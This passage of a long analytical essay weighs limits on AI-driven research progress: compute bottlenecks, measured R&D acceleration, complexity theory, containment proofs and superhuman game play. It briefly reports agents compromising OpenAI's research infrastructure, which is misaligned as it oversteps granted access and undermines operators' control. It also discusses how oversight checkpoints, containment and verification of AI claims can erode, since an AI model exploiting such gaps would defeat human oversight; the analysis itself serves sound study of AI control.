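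A researcher can also replace some experiments with simulations. Kelly argues that simulations must themselves be tested against the real thing, which takes time. That is true of a new kind of simulation, but a proven one can replace many later tests. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for its 767 airliner, and only 11 for the 787 about 25 years later. However, the equations that govern airflow were already well known, and nothing comparable exists for a whole human body. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, thinks that if AI has not brought an explosion of progress by 2036, the most likely reason is a gap between simulation and reality. 张 reports this in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, an article on a discussion among three AI researchers.

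The formula also allows the physical input, P, to grow. If I and P both double, output doubles rather than saturating. Kording and Marinescu treat physical inputs as nearly stationary compared with AI. They point out that US capital input has grown by 3.4 percent a year since 1987, and that the price of an industrial robot took 30 years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000, while the cost of a given AI task halves roughly every six months.

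A reader of Kording's article objected that robots may be limited by their intelligence rather than their hardware. A robot arm that can only repeat one weld becomes far more useful if a better controller lets it do a hundred different jobs, so progress in AI would increase the physical input too. Robots could also help build more robots. If their number doubled every year, there would be about a thousand times as many after ten years. That growth would still be slow compared with software, but the physical input would be far from fixed. Such a pace is uncertain because factories, mines and power stations would have to expand at the same rate.

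Finally, researchers can try to shorten the slow step. In the 1990s, American regulators began approving HIV drugs based on blood tests, without waiting to see whether patients fell ill or died. If a similar test cut the seven years of trials in the example above to two, unlimited intelligence would speed up development by a factor of five instead of 1.43.

Such shortcuts can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. When researchers tested the drugs against a placebo, more patients died on the drugs. Researchers have to check a quick test against the slow outcome it is meant to predict, at least once and often separately for each type of drug. So intelligence can reduce the fixed share, but each reduction may need its own slow experiments. That seems to favour Kelly's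 view in the first few years and Amodei's in the long run.

### When the experiment is a training run

AI research is a good test of these arguments because it involves no patients or chemicals. A researcher with an idea for a better training method trains some small models with it and some without, then checks whether any advantage lasts in larger models. The slow input is *compute*, meaning computer chips and time on them. If AI systems take over the thinking while the supply of chips stays the same, progress might accelerate enormously, which researchers call a software-only intelligence explosion, or it might stall because there is too little compute to run the experiments.

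Compute could run short for experiments, for running the AI researchers, or for training the finished model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats these as separate possible bottlenecks, alongside human labour and data.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure how far labour can replace compute in AI research. In their model, algorithms improve at the rate

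dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms, K is research compute, L is research labour, and θ is a constant. F combines compute and labour in the way that the earlier formula combines physical inputs and intelligence. The exponent φ describes whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort when many researchers work in parallel.

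Once AI can do the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows with A. If labour and compute are substitutes, F eventually grows in proportion to A too, and progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1. Earlier work by Ege Erdil and colleagues found this possible, though the evidence was mixed. If labour and compute are complements, F stops growing when compute runs short, and an explosion requires φ to be greater than 1. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because it would mean a fixed staff of human researchers could also have set off an explosion.

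Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity by looking at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. If companies used much more compute per employee as this happened, the two inputs are probably substitutes. With this approach, they found an elasticity of 2.58, well above the threshold of 1.

Whitfill and Wu then adjusted their measure of compute, because models have grown so much that a given amount of compute allows far fewer experiments at close to full size. With this adjustment, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run more large experiments.

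These results point in opposite directions, and neither is very reliable. They rest on 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. For the calculation based on large experiments, this implies that the number of such experiments never changed, so they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong.

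The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that compute bottlenecks would stop an intelligence explosion early. He argues that elasticities for the rest of the economy were estimated from modest changes in the mix of inputs, and may not hold when research labour grows a thousandfold. Better researchers could also learn more from each chip by running smaller experiments, abandoning hopeless ones early and making fewer mistakes. And algorithms kept improving even as the largest models grew so fast that full-scale experiments became harder to run. This counts against the estimate of zero, though the number of researchers also grew quickly in those years.

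Davidson has also considered how far software could improve before it reached physical limits. The human brain gives a rough indication. It is commonly estimated to perform the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 over thirty years. The largest training runs of 2025 used several hundred times that many. If an algorithm could learn as efficiently as a person, developers could achieve much more with the chips they have. But the comparison doesn't show how many experiments it would take to find such an algorithm.

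Newer theoretical work hasn't settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that compute for experiments could be a strong complement to research labour, but leaves that compute out of its model in order to study when AI labour can replace human labour.

### How much faster is AI research?

By late 2026 the leading companies had begun to publish measurements. OpenAI's agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and in October they completed 46 percent of them without human intervention, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) takes these figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, and notes that the mix of tasks changed over the period. Some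 of the improvement may therefore come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

Agents' results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. If a project were split equally between these two kinds of work, and people had to redo whatever the agents failed at, people would do 48 percent of the work. Perfecting the checks would reduce that to about 38 percent. Raising success on the coding from 25 to 50 percent would reduce it to about 36 percent, a small example of the weak-link pattern.

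Finishing more tasks also doesn't guarantee faster progress if compute is scarce. An earlier OpenAI report from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), called compute a "gating factor" that might matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute supply had also grown a lot, so the record doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

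METR measured output more directly, estimating that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to help from AI. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes this as a sign that AI systems able to improve themselves with little human help may be less than a year away.

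The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Most of the tasks had clear answers, so research with vaguer goals may have sped up less. The recent steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss also fits an acceleration, though it may be a one-off.

Even if the rate has doubled, the ceiling could still be low. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.6, unlimited labour would make research 2.83 times as fast, so a doubling fits that case as well as one with no limit. A doubling is also consistent with Amodei's prediction in "Machines of Loving Grace" that AI would help to build better AI, but with a smaller effect than people might imagine, because of decreasing returns to intelligence. If progress reached four or five times its old rate while compute kept growing at its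 usual pace, a low elasticity would become very hard to defend. If the companies gave their agents far more work and progress stayed at about twice its old rate, the case for a compute bottleneck would be much stronger.

Erdil has long argued that research effort can't drive AI progress alone, because compute and experience of the wider economy have to grow with it. In November 2026 Erdil debated the question with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expects superintelligence in 2027. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil saw about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

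The two agreed on more than Patel had expected, including that either probability is high enough to require serious preparation. Erdil, the more sceptical of the two, expects that within a year AI will be able to control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. He still expects full automation to take more than a decade. No one has measured the elasticity well, so a gap between 20 and 50 percent is not surprising.

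### Delays and checkpoints for overseers

A slow physical step gives overseers time and a place to check what an AI is doing. In the scenario Kelly criticized, the AI has to send rush orders to a dozen laboratories before it can build anything, and any of them could refuse. Many companies that make DNA to order already screen requests for dangerous sequences, and a person can stop such an order without following the AI's reasoning.

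Methods for avoiding slow inputs weaken this protection. A good simulation can replace a laboratory visit, and a quick blood test can replace years of follow-up in which side effects might have appeared. A robotic laboratory removes the technician who might have asked what an experiment was for. Overseers who rely on physical delays should expect to lose some of them as AI improves, and may want to keep some checkpoints even when they are no longer technically needed.

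Software research offers fewer such checkpoints, because a system can change a training program in minutes without ordering anything from outside the company. It still needs chips, and OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows both the value and the weakness of controlling them. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. So a company can stop this kind of work at short notice, but OpenAI did so only after its infrastructure had been compromised.

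In August OpenAI placed further restrictions on one model, Astra, because it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week the compute used for training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. But researchers shifted their work to other models, and this offset about 85 percent of the fall. A limit on one model may therefore change what a company works on without slowing its research much. To slow the research, overseers would have to limit the total compute used for it.

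Overseers outside the companies also get late and incomplete information about what has happened. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to keep it from competitors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models it had as of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months after that date. At twice the old rate of progress, a delay that long covers as much progress as nearly eight months did before.

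Amdahl's law applies to oversight too. Suppose a project takes nine weeks of research and one week of safety review, so the review is a tenth of the total. If AI cuts the research to one day, the review takes seven days out of eight. The review is unchanged but is now the main source of delay, and a company racing its competitors will be tempted to shorten it. Regulators can require a fixed waiting period, as they do for many drugs, but each day of waiting will hold back more research as research gets faster.

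## What computational complexity rules out

Finding the best move in chess takes more calculation than any computer can manage, even though it requires no experiments or new data. Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Some writers believe the theory implies a low limit on what extra intelligence can achieve, because many useful problems seem to need an enormous number of steps no matter who is solving them.

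### Two printing presses

Suppose a print shop has n jobs of known length and two identical presses, and the owner wants to know whether the presses can finish everything by five o'clock. The owner can check a proposed schedule by adding up the times on each press, but finding a schedule that meets the deadline is harder. Each job can go on either press, so there are 2^n possible schedules, and the obvious method is to try them all. A computer that tries a billion schedules a second would take about a second for 30 jobs, 13 days for 50 and 40 trillion years for 100.

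Every extra job doubles the work, so doubling the computing power lets a computer handle just one more job in the same time. A computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more. If the work grew as the square of the number of jobs instead, that computer could handle a thousand times as many. Forecasts of chaotic systems have a similar limit, because each doubling of measurement precision extends the forecast by only a fixed amount of time.

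P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class in which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, whether or not it can find one as quickly. The print shop's problem is in NP, as are Sudoku puzzles and school timetables. It is also *NP-hard*, which means a fast method for solving every case of it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method. Whether P and NP are the same has been an open question since 1971, and most computer scientists believe they differ (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*).

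In 1974, however, Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni showed a faster method than trying every schedule. It divides the jobs into two halves, lists every total that each half could contribute to one press, and looks for a pair of totals that fits. With 100 jobs, each list has 2^50 entries, so the time falls from 40 trillion years to a couple of months, given enough storage. The method doubles the number of jobs that can be scheduled in a given time, while doubling the computing power adds only one job. It still takes exponential time, and reaching 200 jobs in the same couple of months would require another improvement just as large.

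### Felten's argument for slow self-improvement

In January 2018 the computer scientist Edward Felten used diminishing returns of this kind to question Good's intelligence explosion, in a blog post for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. Over more than thirty years, the Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in nearly a straight line, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms had both grown exponentially. Each doubling of resources had therefore added roughly the same number of points. Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that a machine's skill at improving machines grew only with the logarithm of its intelligence. If I is intelligence and T is time, then

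dI/dT = k log I

where k is a constant. Taking k as 1 and logarithms to base 2, a machine with an intelligence of 1,000 would gain about 10 units a year, and a machine with an intelligence of a million would gain about 20. Over long periods, I would grow roughly as T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. Between year 100 and year 1,000, it would rise about fifteenfold.

The usual argument for an intelligence explosion starts from a different equation, dI/dT = kI, which gives exponential growth. *Why AI may not foom* derives this equation from what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine a thousand times more intelligent would then make progress a thousand times faster, instead of twice as fast.

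Felten's result depends heavily on the unit used to measure intelligence. Elo ratings are logarithmic, and a gain of about 120 points doubles a player's odds of winning. If each doubling of resources adds 60 points, the odds grow as the square root of the resources. Replacing the logarithm in Felten's equation with a square root makes intelligence grow as T². If each doubling adds 120 points, the odds grow in proportion to the resources, and the equation gives exponential growth. The same chess record could therefore support a prediction of slow or explosive growth, depending on whether progress in machine design behaves more like a rating or like the odds.

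Felten acknowledged that nobody can be sure machine design is like chess, though he found similar diminishing returns very plausible. His more modest conclusion, that Good was wrong to say an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, holds up better than the equation. The philosopher David Thorstad similarly argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the idea of runaway self-improvement rests on growth assumptions with too little support. But T log T is also a growth assumption with no better support.

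The writer Ramez Naam makes a related argument that if designing a mind is an N² problem, doubling the designer's ability raises the level of mind it can design by a factor of only √2. A machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one only about 70 percent as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the machine could match its own intelligence by copying itself. Naam also assumes a fixed amount of computing power, although an intelligent machine might well acquire more. Gwern adds that even steeply diminishing returns can matter. A human brain has 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and each extra neuron probably helped less than the one before, yet people have changed the planet far more than cats have.

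### What hardness theorems leave open

According to Gwern, the argument from computational complexity assumes that real tasks are hard in the technical sense, so that anyone can solve only small cases. It also assumes that better solvers can handle only slightly larger cases, that the extra reward is slight too, and that slight rewards don't add up over time. Gwern thinks each of these assumptions is doubtful or false.

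NP-hardness is about a problem's worst cases, which the print shop may never face. Suppose every job lasts a whole number of minutes and none takes more than an hour. A computer can then go through the jobs one at a time, keeping a table of every total that one press could reach. With 100 jobs, the totals can't exceed 6,000 minutes, so this takes at most about 600,000 steps. The computer that needed 40 trillion years before would finish in less than a thousandth of a second. The problem is NP-hard only because the theorem covers job lengths with dozens of digits.

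Many hardness theorems also apply only to exact answers. If the owner starts with the longest job and always gives the next longest to whichever press will be free first, the work will take at most a sixth longer than under the best possible schedule, as Ronald Graham proved in 1969. But for some NP-hard problems, even finding a rough approximation is NP-hard in the worst case.

The success of practical solvers suggests that easy cases are common. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour through a list of cities. For 85,900 cities, the number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits, but researchers have found a tour and proved that it is the shortest. Gwern reports that by 2007 others had found a tour of 1.9 million places around the world that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible.

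Another NP-hard problem is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables meets a list of logical conditions. Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps, and no known method guarantees an answer in even 1.99999^n steps (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*). Yet in 2012 Jussi Rintanen's planning program solved a SAT problem with 1.46 million variables and 141.5 million conditions. In April 2026, mathematicians at Carnegie Mellon University settled an open problem by combining SAT solvers with code written by language models (The Decoder, *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*).

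This evidence is somewhat selective, because people keep using solvers on the kinds of problem where they work. Cryptographers construct problems with no structure that a solver could exploit, and solvers can then fail with only a few hundred variables. Trying all 2^128 values of a modern encryption key would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion guesses a second. Complexity does seem to rule out that sort of feat for both people and machines. But someone may still be able to steal a key that nobody can guess. Gwern recalls that the documents Edward Snowden leaked showed America's National Security Agency (NSA) tapping cables and intercepting computers in the post, so it did not have to solve the mathematical problem.

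The belief that P and NP differ is also unproved. In June 2026 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow saw no workable approach to the question, according to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026). In November OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a version of P ≠ NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that this does not settle P ≠ NP, because ordinary computers can manipulate 0s and 1s in many other ways, which gives them more freedom to find shortcuts. Still, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that week that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt "not far" away.

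Either answer to the P versus NP question might matter less in practice than people expect. A proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't make the easy cases of NP-hard problems any harder, and a proof that P = NP might provide only a method that is too slow to use. An algorithm that takes n^100 steps counts as polynomial, for example, but it needs more than 10^30 steps even when n is 2. Aaronson has also pointed out that P ≠ NP would limit brains as well as computers. He says robots would "merely need to be smarter than us" to defeat humanity, with better rules of thumb than ours.

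Small advantages can also add up, especially in competition. Gwern compares the 2016 chess program Komodo, rated 3358, with Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882. The gap gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. Ignoring draws, it would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches, even though neither player can search chess exhaustively.

### Two discoveries of 2026

Problems differ in whether better methods remain to be found and in how useful those methods would be. Two discoveries by Anthropic's models in 2026 show how widely the results can vary.

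3SUM asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and decades of work had produced only slight improvements. Many researchers assumed that nobody could lower the exponent below 2, and used that assumption as evidence that dozens of other problems were hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered the exponent to 1.9992. The same method lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest routes between every pair of points in a network.

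Claude found the central algorithm in a single session with no human input, after Anthropic had asked it to check and improve some cryptographic constructions. Earlier researchers had shown how to turn 3SUM into the task of computing selected entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. Fast multiplication methods computed all the entries, not just the selected ones. The new algorithm follows one of these methods, published in 1982, but skips the branches that don't contribute to a selected entry. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other methods and failed. After receiving Claude's algorithm, they simplified and extended it.

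The new method divides the number of steps by n^0.0008, which saves less than 2 percent on a list of a billion numbers. To halve the work, n would have to be a 377-digit number, far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. These figures also ignore the constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous", so the new method would almost certainly be slower on any real list. They expect better exponents to follow, as happened with matrix multiplication. Volker Strassen reduced that exponent from 3 to 2.81 in 1969, and it is now below 2.372, though most of the later methods are also too slow to use.

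Attacks on HAWK had much more room to improve in practice. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST. Earlier researchers had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the underlying mathematics would help an attacker, but not whether anyone could find one in HAWK. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and that the researcher guiding the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

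For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38. At a billion steps a second, that cuts the time from 585 years to under five minutes. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but their keys would have to be twice as long to provide the security the designers had promised, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal. The designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the attack.

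The attack still takes exponential time, so in theory HAWK remains a hard problem. But like Horowitz and Sahni's improvement on the print shop's schedule, the attack reduces the exponent of an exponential, where a change of two fifths is enormous. The 3SUM improvement changes the power of n by one part in 2,500, which makes almost no difference, though a theorist would probably rank it as the more important discovery.

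Neither discovery contradicts a theorem, because the difficulty of 3SUM and the security of HAWK were both assumptions. Experts trusted them largely because nobody had found a better algorithm or attack. Many of the supposed limits in this field are also assumptions, and some will probably turn out to be wrong. Others have held up well. Mythos Preview also attacked AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, and made the best attack on a weakened version 200 to 800 times faster. That attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, and the full cipher is unaffected. After 25 years of scrutiny, AES seems to have fewer weaknesses left to find than HAWK had after two.

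HAWK was never in use, so the attack put no data at risk. Later discoveries may be more serious. On 2 December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some cryptography already in use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later (Sabin, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, 2026).

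### Can anyone guarantee containment?

Computers cannot solve some problems, however long they run. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide correctly, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use this result in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021) to argue that nobody could guarantee the containment of a superintelligence.

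Their proof assumes a perfect harm-checker, which can always tell whether running a given program would harm people. For any program, it is possible to write a second program that runs the first in isolation and then does something harmful if the first ever stops. The second program causes harm exactly when the first stops, so checking the second for harm would also determine whether the first stops. A perfect harm-checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

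The proof is sound, but it rules out only a checker that is right about every program. Overseers can avoid running harmful programs without such a checker by refusing to run anything they can't show to be safe. They would also turn away some harmless programs, and so would not meet the paper's definition of containment, which requires letting harmless programs run.

People can also settle the particular cases they care about even when a problem is undecidable in general. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible for their size before stopping. No general method can identify them, and when their paper appeared, nobody had been able to prove that about 40 programs of one small size would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining cases of that size with a computer-checked proof.

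Using a general-purpose programming language does not in itself prevent engineers from proving a program correct. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can prove restricted kinds of program correct, such as those for train scheduling. They think this can't help with a superintelligence, which would use a general-purpose language and take in the state of the whole world. But in 2009 researchers in Australia proved that the seL4 operating system kernel, about 8,700 lines of code in the general-purpose language C, does what its specification requires. They could do this because its developers had designed it with proof in mind. Overseers could similarly let a powerful system write programs but run only those that come with a proof of safety that a simple checker accepts.

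Proving that a whole AI system is safe would be far harder. Nobody has precisely specified what counts as harming people, and current AI systems consist of billions of learned numbers that nobody arranged to make proofs possible. These obstacles are serious, but they don't come from the halting problem. The halting problem applies to simple programs as much as to a superintelligence, and a more intelligent overseer could not escape it either, so it has no bearing on how much harder oversight becomes as the AI's lead in ability over its overseer grows.

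### Answers that an overseer can check

The *verification gap* is the difference in difficulty between producing a piece of work and checking it. For NP-hard problems such as the print shop's, checking a proposed solution is much easier than finding one, which helps the overseer. If a superintelligent system finds a schedule that finishes by five o'clock, the owner can confirm the finishing time by addition, without knowing how the system found the schedule or whether the system can be trusted.

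Claims that no such schedule exists, or that a given schedule is the best one, are much harder to check. Given the distances, a computer can measure the winning tour of 85,900 cities in a moment, but proving that no shorter tour exists took about 136 years of computer time, spread across many machines. For SAT, Alman and Vassilevska Williams report that the best known ways of verifying a "no" answer with certainty are no faster than solving the problem. Marco Carmosino and colleagues have conjectured that nothing substantially faster exists. Checkers that accept a tiny chance of error need only about 2^(n/2) steps. Interactive proofs, in which the checker questions the solver, build on the same idea.

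An AI system might tell its overseers that its plan is the best available, or that every safer plan would fail. Even if this is true, there may be no proof short enough for anyone to read. Overseers can often ask for a weaker claim that they can check, such as a limit on how much better any other plan could be, and for many purposes this is enough. For example, if a print shop has 16 hours of work, its two presses need at least eight hours to finish it, so a schedule of eight hours and ten minutes is at most ten minutes longer than the shortest possible one.

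The same difference affects the search for flaws. The HAWK attack was fairly easy to verify, because researchers could run it and see whether it recovered a key. The attack on weakened AES requires far too much computation to run. Mythos Preview took a week to find it, and two researchers, who were not cryptographers, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Researchers had no similar test to confirm that HAWK was secure, and two years of expert review had missed the flaw. Overseers who ask an AI system to look for weaknesses in a plan can therefore test many of the ones it reports, but if it reports none, they have to rely on its ability and honesty.

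## Where AI has gone far beyond people

Chaos, missing data, slow experiments and hard calculations all limit performance, but they don't show how far below those limits people are. One way to find out is to look for signs that the human brain is a poor guide to what is possible. Another is to measure how far machines have already surpassed the best people at some tasks.

### What holds the brain back

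The brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of the energy a resting body uses. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. The brain can't grow much larger, because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Signals travel along the fastest nerve fibres at about 120 metres a second, more than a million times slower than in optical cable. Most people can hold only about four separate items in mind at once, which is why they write long arguments down.

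People also faced little evolutionary pressure to be good at mathematics or science. Evolution favoured whatever helped them leave descendants, and writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for brains to have changed much in response.

People usually reply that evolution may have stopped increasing intelligence at the point where more of it became less useful. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years and then stopped growing. If extra intelligence had remained very useful, they argue, brains should have kept growing.

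But this shows only that the drawbacks of a bigger brain came to outweigh the benefits for the person who had it. The drawbacks included dangerous births and a greater need for food, and a machine faces neither. Some of the benefits also went to other people. If someone invented a better fish trap, the neighbours would soon copy it, so the whole group gained from a brain that one family had to feed. Evolution could therefore have stopped enlarging the brain long before further growth stopped helping the group. A machine that can easily think more would go past that point, but biology doesn't show how much more useful the extra thinking would be.

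### Ability and achievement among people

People differ a good deal in ability although their brains use about the same energy, so we can at least see whether the returns to intelligence diminish within the human range. According to a popular view, the threshold hypothesis, intelligence stops mattering for creative achievement above a fairly modest level, often put at an IQ of 120.

The best test comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in the United States in 1971. Very able children all get nearly everything right on ordinary school tests, so the researchers compared them by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a test for university applicants about five years older. In 2005 Jonathan Wai, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 1,975 participants from the top 1 percent, more than twenty years after they took the test. Those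 in the top quarter of this group were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a patent, a high income or a permanent post at a leading university. If there is a threshold for these achievements, it is not within the top 1 percent.

A high score at 13 may also bring opportunities, so ability may not explain all of the difference. The benefit of higher ability also depends on the kind of achievement. Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues compared the earnings of about 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a military entrance test. Scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off, and the top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Heads of large Swedish companies also tend to be clever but not exceptional. Very high pay probably depends more on luck, background and choice of career than getting a patent does.

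None of these studies covers anyone more able than the ablest people. Evidence about that range has to come from machines.

### Chess and Go

Chess has the longest record. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports that programs took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner, rated around 800, to surpassing the best human player. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports that Go programs took more than 30 years to do the same. In both games, programs kept improving after they passed the best people, so the top of the human range was not a natural limit.

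Testers rate the best chess engines at about 3,600, while the highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. By the Elo formula, Carlsen at his peak would score about 1.6 points on average in a hundred games against such an engine. The rating gap between the best engines and Carlsen is about a third of the gap between Carlsen and a beginner. This comparison is rough because engines earn their ratings almost entirely by playing other engines.

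The high rate of draws between chess engines suggests that they are now close to a ceiling. When DeepMind's program AlphaZero played itself, about 88 percent of games were drawn at one second a move, and about 98 percent at one minute a move. If two engines draw 98 percent of their games and the better one wins the rest, it scores 0.51 points a game, a lead of only 7 Elo points. Organisers of engine tournaments now start games from unbalanced openings to reduce the number of draws.

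Even so, the engines don't play perfectly. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes positions that Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, rates as winning for itself because it has more pieces, though the extra pieces can never break through. Leela Chess Zero, a leading engine based on a neural network, does no better on them. Such mistakes are so rare that human players still lose to the engines.

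Go has no such crowding at the top, because the usual scoring rules make draws impossible. In 2017 a successor of AlphaGo that had learned only by playing itself won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A year later the Chinese program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, a two-stone head start and still won. But superhuman play can have flaws. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program with a strategy that researchers had found by searching for the program's weaknesses. The program failed to detect that Pelrine was slowly surrounding a large group of its stones.

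The best human performance can also rise. *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalic and Vaci) analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite chess players over four decades. Their play improved substantially after personal computers and the internet arrived in the late 1990s, and again after neural-network engines appeared. The champions of the 1980s were therefore some way below what people could achieve, though nobody could have shown this at the time.

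### Playing without a rook

A rating gap shows how often the stronger side wins from an equal start. Games at odds, in which the stronger side starts without one of its pieces, show how large an advantage skill can overcome. These games are closer to the situation of an overseer, who may be less able than an AI system but starts with control of its permissions and power supply.

Chess engines have won matches against grandmasters at knight odds, meaning that the engine starts without one of its knights. For decades most players assumed that a grandmaster with this advantage would beat any machine, and the engine Komodo Dragon's record of 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses against grandmasters seemed to confirm it. Developers then trained versions of Leela specifically for odds games. *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), from the Leela project, reports that one of them beat the grandmaster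 Aleksandr Lenderman at knight odds with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players, lost matches in 2025 at both knight odds and rook odds.

| Leela starts without | Opponent | Opponent's time for the game | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 83% |
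| A knight | Nakamura | A few minutes | 88% |
| A rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 68% |
| A rook | 17 players, from club players to masters | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 71% |
| A queen, against an opponent missing a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 41% |

*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes the last of these contests. Grandmaster Xiong was the only player to come out ahead. More than a dozen other titled players tried at the same speed, and only one got close to an even score.

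The odds versions win by making the game difficult for a person. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that keeping up the tension matters more in odds games than finding the best move, and that Leela often has to accept an even worse position to create winning chances. It avoids swapping pieces because eight pieces against nine is a better ratio than four against five. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), nobody won a 90-minute game with an accuracy score below 97 percent, and some players with scores above 90 percent lost.

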